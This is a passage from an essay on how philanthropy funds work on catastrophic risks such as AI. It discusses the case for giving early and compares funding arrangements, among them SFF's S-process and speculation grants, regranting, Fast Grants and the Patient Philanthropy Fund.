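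Spending has caught up with the advice. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion early in 2026. Coefficient's planned $1 billion for AI that year equals a tenth of his fortune, although some of the money comes from other donors. His fortune also has to pay for Coefficient's other causes, so the rate for the part available to AI must be higher.

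### Giving before the AI money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that small donors should hurry as well. Kaufman runs a project at the non-profit SecureBio that looks for new pathogens. Many Anthropic employees shared the outlook of effective altruism and might soon have billions of dollars to give. The organisations Kaufman most wanted to support would then be short of capacity instead of money. Because they would need time to grow, an early gift that prepared them to use the later money well would be especially valuable.

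Kaufman imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or give half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9 per cent to the charity's income if given this year, but only 1 per cent if given next year. By the rule in the worked example, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year as next year. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

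Kaufman and his wife Julia acted on the argument. They gave $142,488 in 2025, or 81 per cent of their income, and drew $72,000 from savings to do so. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Kaufman added a reason unrelated to Anthropic's employees. He argued that savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well. They matter only if the world stays fairly normal, which he thought increasingly unlikely. Acting on this reasoning is safer for a couple with about $1 million to fall back on than for most people.

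Some of the forecast has come true. A prediction market had put the median date for Anthropic's listing at June 2027, and Kaufman mentioned a possible valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months before that date at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press story on KSL. Employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares early in 2026, but many of their other shares remain locked, so small donors can still give before those shares can be sold.

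The advantage of giving early is also smaller for AI safety as a whole than for Kaufman's imaginary charity. If the planned rise in Coefficient's AI grants, from $400 million to $1 billion, is typical of the whole field, a dollar given in 2025 did up to 2.4 times as much good as one held for a year. If new AI donors then add 1% to 10% of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, a dollar given at the end of 2026 would do 1.3 to 4.5 times as much good as one held until the new money arrived a year later.

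Kaufman acknowledged that the money might not come, because Anthropic could fail or its employees could prefer other causes. Transformer suggested the employees might buy superyachts. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money well is hard and does not happen automatically.

The collapse of FTX is a warning that money meant for philanthropy can disappear. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, another essay from December 2025, recalled that people in effective altruism had only begun to discuss how sudden wealth was changing their movement when that wealth disappeared. Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic's employees had earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their gifts, as happened after FTX, even if the AI industry collapsed. Future gifts would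 still not be guaranteed. The safest early gifts therefore pay for things that would be useful even if no more money came, such as training or a better accounting system.

Large funders can make the same calculation and spend earlier themselves, which leaves small donors less to gain from doing so. But Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers limits how much it can spend early, and a small donor who knows one organisation well may still fund it sooner.

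Kaufman's argument also applies only to organisations that the new donors will want to support. Transformer doubted that much Anthropic money would go to MIRI or to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If that is right, these two groups' income will not jump next year, and a donor who prefers them has no special reason to give sooner because of the Anthropic money.

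## Funding arrangements meant to act earlier

A donor who wants to give early can still be slow, because somebody has to notice the danger, find people to work on it, decide whether to fund them and send the money. The Ford Foundation already knew about nuclear weapons when it turned the Pugwash scientists down in 1960, so the delay came at the funding decision. Molecular nanotechnology was held up at the first step, since no major foundation seems to have examined the risk until 2015. Donors have tried several arrangements for removing particular delays, but hardly anyone has evaluated them.

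### Searching for neglected risks

In 2014 Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, tried to notice dangers sooner by working through a list of them and doing shallow investigations of those that looked promising to fund.

Asteroids are one example. An American scientific panel had put the chance of an impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000 per year, or 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the asteroids large enough to cause one, and none of those was going to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. GiveWell therefore put the remaining risk, from the other 7 per cent, at about 1 in 100,000 for the century. Volcanic eruptions big enough to ruin harvests looked more dangerous, at up to 1 per cent per century, but nobody could predict or prevent them.

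The top three candidates were biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset warming) and AI, in that order. The staff member who wrote the ranking guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two, but Karnofsky noted that he was more hopeful about it. Twelve years later, the same organisation planned to spend about $1 billion on AI in a single year. The order was wrong, but the search had brought AI to the attention of people who could change their minds about it.

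The search mostly brought a much larger donor to dangers that a few people were already working on. Sloan had spent ten years on biosecurity, and a few donors had been paying for work on AI since the mid-2000s. Geoengineering had attracted less notice. GiveWell found only about $10 million a year for research on reflecting sunlight, mostly from governments, and no foundation committed to the subject. But scientists already wanted to do the research, and Bill Gates was personally paying for some of it.

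Mirror bacteria are the best example of a danger that Open Philanthropy funded work on before others did. It came to that work indirectly, through the staff it hired after choosing biosecurity. A donor who investigates a risk can also find a reason not to spend. Nanotechnology had yet to be investigated when GiveWell published its ranking, and the review a year later found no significant risk yet.

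GiveWell admitted that its investigations were "far from comprehensive". It chose risks that it already had some reason to consider promising areas for funding, often because someone in its network had suggested them. Most of the people it could find who compared such risks were connected to effective altruism. A danger that nobody in this circle had heard of would probably have been left out, and no one has tried to find out how many such dangers there were.

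### Creating projects instead of waiting for applications

A funder that knows about a danger can wait for applications, which grantmakers call passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, the funder thinks of a project and looks for someone to run it, or finds a promising person and helps them design a project. Active grantmaking is meant to find grantees faster.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has done this on a small scale through the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund it started in 2022. Christian Ruhl, who managed the fund, had studied how governments might stop a nuclear war once it had begun, work that gets much less funding than prevention. He then developed a proposal with the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis. The fund gave $400,000 for the project to Lewis's research centre and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

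This was nearly a quarter of the $1.68 million the fund granted in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Another grant, of $250,000, paid for a new series of talks among American, Russian and Chinese experts, much like the early Pugwash meetings. By December 2025 the fund had spent $3.57 million in total and had $7.46 million left. Three-quarters of all the money donors had ever given it arrived that year, so the unspent balance does not necessarily mean the fund was slow. The report describes each grant's purpose, but nobody outside the organisation has published an assessment of the results.

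A small active fund depends heavily on the person who supplies its ideas. Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* argued in detail that donors still neglected the worst biological threats after COVID-19. Open Philanthropy then hired him for its own biosecurity team.

### Kim's critique

Sophie Kim (2026) critiqued both methods in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, which she wrote while developing a course for AI safety grantmakers. She argued that passive grantmaking requires too much of applicants, who have to work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and be the right people to run it. The people who best understand what is missing usually have important jobs they do not want to leave, so their ideas never become applications.

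In active grantmaking, the grantmaker has to come up with projects instead of leaving that to applicants, and has little time to do it. Kim notes that evaluations at Coefficient Giving regularly take months. A grantmaker with a good idea can offer it only to people in their own network, and may need to persuade one of them to quit a job. Sometimes the grantmaker persuades someone to apply, discovers during the evaluation that they are a poor fit, and has to turn them down.

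Kim would separate the work into three jobs. One person would diagnose what the field needs, another would turn that need into a plan ready for funding, and a grantmaker would then only have to judge whether a particular applicant could carry it out. Two organisations are trying parts of this:

- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, runs an open call named the Launch Sequence for projects that prepare the world for advanced AI. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea. Authors don't have to run the project, because the institute helps to find funders and a leader.
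- Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find problems that belong to nobody, define them and make them easy for somebody else to take on.

Some readers doubted that the jobs should be separate. People often work harder on a project when the idea is their own, and anyone who knows a subject well enough to write its strategy might as well make the grants too. But AIM, a charity incubator, seems to do well by matching founders with ideas it has chosen.

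Kim is right about the gap between having an idea and being free to pursue it. One reader replied that they had spent five to eight years suggesting projects to other people because they were too busy to start them. The mirror bacteria assessment also began roughly as Kim recommends, with a funder's staff suggesting it and a scientist at MIT doing the work. Her claim that large funders have no written strategy for success is weaker, because it rests on private conversations. Coefficient's staff had published a list of gaps in the field two months earlier, though that is less than a plan. Neither the Launch Sequence nor Atlas has been evaluated yet, so the case for Kim's remedy still rests mostly on reasoning.

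### Funds led by an expert for a few years

Many rich people have no staff to manage their giving. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy thinks they delay giving because they believe they would first have to build a foundation, which some put off until they retire and others leave to their wills. Investors do not have this problem because they can hand their money to a specialist fund manager.

Garg copied that model. Renaissance writes down a goal that it hopes to achieve within three to five years, recruits a leader in the field to run a fund for it, and then looks for donors. The donors are like limited partners, who invest in a private fund and leave the decisions to its manager, except that they get no money back. This could remove several delays, because donors no longer have to hire experts, find grantees or develop a strategy.

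Renaissance "catalyzed" more than $200 million in its first year, according to *Can donors save science?* (2025), ChinaTalk's interview with Garg. That total probably includes money that donors promised or gave on Renaissance's advice, so it may be much more than the funds had spent. Garg called the year very strong but acknowledged that he was grading himself, and there is no independent evaluation.

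Only some of the work concerns catastrophes. The funds he described use AI to speed up mathematics, improve the delivery of public benefits and deal with climate emergencies such as runaway warming. This may be a limitation of the model, because Renaissance has no fortune of its own and has to interest donors in every goal, which is easier for AI and mathematics than for a danger that most people have never heard of or think ridiculous. A fixed term can also cause problems. MacArthur's nuclear programme also had a clear goal and an end date, and the foundation left the field when it decided it could not reach the goal in time.

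### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who supported AI safety early on. Before each round of grants, it recruits a panel of recommenders to read the applications. Tallinn developed this method, called the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation), with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

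Each recommender enters numbers for each applicant, including how much good the first dollar would do and the amount at which another dollar would do no good. The software draws a line or curve between the two. It then lets the recommenders take turns giving away the donor's money, $1,000 at a time, to whichever applicant they think would use it best at that point. The donor decides how much to trust each recommender, and more trusted recommenders direct more money. Recommenders can also vote to hold money back for a later round.

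Suppose a donor trusts Ann, Ben and Cal equally and asks them to give away $300,000. For simplicity, they take turns allocating $50,000 at a time, and the value of each additional dollar falls linearly.

| Recommender | Group A: first dollar | Group A: no value after | Group B: first dollar | Group B: no value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | $200,000 | 0.6 | $400,000 |
| Ben | 0 | – | 0.8 | $400,000 |
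| Cal | 0 | – | 0.8 | $400,000 |

Ann gives her first $50,000 to A. Ben gives his to B, which lowers the value of B's next dollar from 0.8 to 0.7 for Ben and Cal. Cal still gives to B. On Ann's next turn, another dollar is worth 0.75 to her at A and 0.45 at B, so she chooses A. Ben and Cal choose B again. Group A ends up with $100,000 and B with $200,000.

A majority vote would have given A nothing, because two of the three recommenders think it worthless. Averaging their numbers would have given it $50,000. The method therefore lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that the others dislike, which is useful when a danger is new and most experts are unconvinced. It would also fund a bad idea that had one persuasive supporter.

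The fund partly moved back towards consensus in 2025 by adding an artificial recommender that uses the average of everyone's numbers. This recommender accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The human recommenders often disagreed with the average. MIRI received nothing based on it, but a group of three recommenders assigned to projects on AI and freedom gave MIRI $1.56 million.

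Applicants can benefit from asking for a lot. If a recommender believes that a group could use $1 million, the software still assigns the group's next dollar half the value of its first after $500,000. If the group could use only $500,000, its next dollar would be assigned no value at that point. Recommenders also have little time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a three-time recommender, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. He had struggled to find good applicants in 2021, but by 2025 many were growing too large for the fund to support fully.

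The fund also tries to attract other donors. In 2025, it recommended $9.7 million in matching pledges, which groups receive only if others also give. These pledges could make grantees less dependent on Tallinn, but they can't help a group that nobody else wants to fund.

The fund's unusual method for choosing grants has not led it to support work on many unusual risks. About $29 million of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. AI was no longer obscure by then. The fund recommended $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which prepares for catastrophes that destroy food supplies. For 2026, it planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. Human enhancement includes research on increasing human intelligence, and at least one would-be AI grantmaker had struggled to interest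 Coefficient in that subject.

Nobody has published a test of whether this method produces better grants than an ordinary committee would. A donor could run one by using both to assess the same applications, funding some of the choices from each, and asking outside experts a few years later to judge the results without knowing how each grant was chosen.

### Grants within a week, marked later

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its full grant rounds take six to eight months. For people who cannot wait, the fund has about 40 "speculators", each typically with a budget of $400,000. Any of them can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

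Speculators have to answer for their choices afterwards. The next panel of recommenders values every such grant, and the fund adjusts the speculator's budget:

*new budget = old budget − grant + (value of the grant × multiplier)*

The recommenders judge how much good a speculator's grant did, measured against the best dollar anyone gave in that round. The speculator's budget then grows by that value times a multiplier, which depends on how much money Tallinn wants speculators to have in future. In *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. If the recommenders decide it did as much good as $33,000 of the best money, and the multiplier is 3, her budget becomes $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000, or $249,000. If they decide the grant was worthless, she has $150,000 left.

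With a multiplier of 3, Alice breaks even if her grant is a third as good as the best one, so speculators can profit without choosing especially well. They also do best by predicting what the next panel will like. That panel judges the grant some months later, usually too soon to know whether the project reduced any risk.

In 2025 the recommenders funded groups that speculators had already given about $6.7 million. Only $0.59 million of this exceeded the amounts the recommenders thought right, so the quick decisions mostly matched the slow ones. But seven groups on the published list account for the whole $0.59 million, so the figure apparently leaves out any quick grants to groups the recommenders turned down, which are the most likely to have been mistakes.

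The quick grants now also influence which applications enter the full round. Only applications backed by a speculator are guaranteed a place, and more than 95 per cent of those that recommenders evaluated in the past had such backing. The speculators who have made their names public include Eliezer Yudkowsky and other well-known people in AI safety. An applicant who interests none of the 40 speculators therefore has little chance, even though the full round was designed so that one supporter would be enough.

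### Other regranting

In regranting, a funder gives budgets to other people and lets them choose the grants. This shortens the search for grantees because each person knows about different projects, and it removes the wait for a committee. The FTX Future Fund used regranting before collapsing in 2022.

Lightspeed Grants offered decisions within 60 days in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, applicants who needed a faster decision could ask for a "venture grant", and Lightspeed would adjust the evaluators' budgets later. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million of the $21.29 million in a round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for the second half of 2023.

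Manifund, a website for funding projects, gives budgets to regrantors and treats speed as one of its main principles. A group that knows a month sooner that money is coming can start hiring a month sooner. But regrantors don't have to read applications. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* reports that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive and that applicants could not tell whether anyone with a budget would look at their project. The quality of the regrantors also varied a lot, and the reviewer was baffled by the choice of one who had left a research group to start a company that would make AI more capable.

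That is one person's opinion, and no one has systematically compared regrantors' choices with those of professional staff. For a donor, the trade-off seems reasonable when grants are small and mistakes do little harm. It is riskier when a grant could speed up a dangerous technology, because a single careless regrantor can approve a grant that a committee would have rejected.

### Fast Grants

In March 2020, American scientists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their government grants to COVID-19 research. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen agreed on a remedy in a five-minute call, according to Fortune (2023). RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021) quotes an article in which they and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu recalled that they had expected the government to make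 decisions in days or even hours.

Fast Grants took ten days to set up, with money from several donors. The application took under half an hour, decisions took about 48 hours, and the money arrived within a week. The scheme received 4,000 applications in its first week.

The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 32 per cent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without it. One grant supported SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test from Yale. Its inventors could not get money in time from their school of public health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

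This survey is some of the best evidence for any of these arrangements, but it comes from people who had received money and might want more. Nobody reported what happened to the scientists whom Fast Grants turned down. If many of them found money elsewhere and did the same work, the 64 per cent is too high. The survey also measured only whether research happened, and much of that research may have had no effect on the pandemic. Asparouhova (2023), who reviewed Fast Grants alongside regranting and similar schemes, describes the measures of their impact as qualitative. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023) reports that some scientists disapprove of such grants.

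Fast Grants worked quickly partly because the world already had thousands of virologists with laboratories. Two-day decisions would have achieved much less for AI safety in 2014, when almost all the work took place at two institutes. Fast Grants also began after the pandemic did, so it removed the delays in deciding and paying but not the delay in noticing the risk. Open Philanthropy's large programme on AI started eight to eleven years after Yudkowsky's warning, and cutting an eight-month grant decision to two days would have shortened that wait by less than a tenth.

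### Money held in reserve

The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge also runs, is for donors who accept the case for waiting. It invests their money and will spend it when an exceptional need or opportunity appears, perhaps decades or centuries from now. Nobody would then have to raise that money during a crisis.

Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund began with $1 million and now has about $3.25 million in a global share index. Until the right moment to spend more, it gives away less than 1 per cent a year to keep its committee in practice. It lists grants of $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025, the last to the evaluation group METR.

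Founders Pledge plans to turn the Patient Philanthropy Fund into an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years. Its organisers said in the comments on *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* that the ten-year option requires at least $10 million. With a return of 5 per cent after inflation and no new gifts, the fund would take about 23 years to grow from $3.25 million to $10 million, and 70 years to reach $100 million, so it needs many more donors to reach either amount sooner.

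MacArthur's departure from nuclear security gave the fund an early chance to act. Philip Trammell, who sits on its committee, thought such a fund would be most useful during sudden falls in funding of this sort. According to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*, the fund helped pay for Toma's analysis of the damage. That was sensible for a fund of its size, since even its present $3.25 million would cover only about eight months of the shortfall Toma expected.

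The committee must also recognise the exceptional moment when it arrives. Rapid progress in AI might be one, but the fund has given the subject almost nothing. In its report for 2025, the fund described a quiet year as exactly what safeguarding the future looks like. It is hard to see how such a year could ever count as a failure, as with a year without nuclear war. Nobody has evaluated the fund's judgement, because it has not yet made a large grant. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective donations, no longer recommends the fund because it changed which evaluators it relies on. It did not find anything wrong with the fund.

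### Paying after the work is done

One reader of Kim's essay thought funders should pay people after they succeed, because it is easier to recognize good work than to predict it. A prize does this for a goal announced in advance, while retroactive funding can also reward work that nobody asked for. Mowshowitz would like people who make large contributions to be able to expect such a reward, and thinks it could free them to choose their next project.

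Prize money arrives too late to pay for the work it rewards. The Singularity Institute had very little money in 2004, ten years before Bostrom's book helped make the institute's subject respectable. A prize in 2014 would not have covered anyone's living costs in 2005. Until a prize is awarded, the people doing the work must either be rich or borrow from someone who accepts that they may fail.

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which will be obvious only after ten years. An investor who wants 5 per cent a year needs to get back $163,000 on average, so the prize for success must be $1.63 million. If there is only an even chance that the prize-giver will still exist and keep the promise, the prize must be $3.3 million. Philanthropic promises can fail, as FTX's grantees found. A donor who paid the $100,000 at the start would take on the same risk of failure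 without having to persuade an investor.

Scott Alexander tried to find such investors for projects that ACX Grants, his blog's grants programme, had not funded. An archive page titled *Survival and Flourishing Fund* preserves his announcement. People could buy "impact shares" in a project, and if it did well, one of five potential buyers might later purchase them. The buyers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the next round of ACX Grants. For legal reasons, investors had to give any profit to charity, though they could still lose their money. The announcement describes the plan but gives no results.

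Success is also hard to judge when a prize is for preventing a catastrophe. A vaccine prize can depend on whether the vaccine works, but the winner of a prevention prize would have to show that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. A prize for early warnings might encourage people to exaggerate, and would probably go to people who warned of dangers that became famous rather than to those who quietly helped to stop one.

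The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants avoid part of this difficulty because Tallinn pays the workers immediately and carries the financial risk. The later judgement affects only how much the speculator can give away next time.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Delay removed | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic search | Noticing a risk | Led Open Philanthropy to biosecurity and AI, and indirectly to mirror bacteria | Misses dangers unknown to the searchers' network |
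| Active grantmaking | Finding grantees | Individual successes, no overall evaluation | Takes a lot of staff time and relies on personal contacts |
| Separating ideas from people | Finding grantees | Two recent attempts, no evaluation | People may care less about somebody else's idea |
| Renaissance's expert-led funds | Hiring staff, finding grantees | Over $200 million "catalyzed" in its first year, no independent evaluation | Each goal has to attract donors |
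| Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds | Waiting for consensus | $34.33 million recommended in 2025, no test of quality | One main donor, and six to eight months per round |
| Speculation grants | Deciding and paying | Amounts mostly match later judgements, but rejected groups are missing | Favours people the speculators already know or like |
| Other regranting | Finding grantees, deciding | No systematic evaluation | Inactive or careless regrantors |
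| Fast Grants | Deciding and paying | Survey of recipients | Needs a field that is ready to use the money |
| Patient Philanthropy Fund | Raising money in a crisis | No large grant to judge | Very small, with no clear sign of when to spend |
| Retroactive funding | Deciding which work deserves money | No results for catastrophic risks | Somebody else must pay for the early work |
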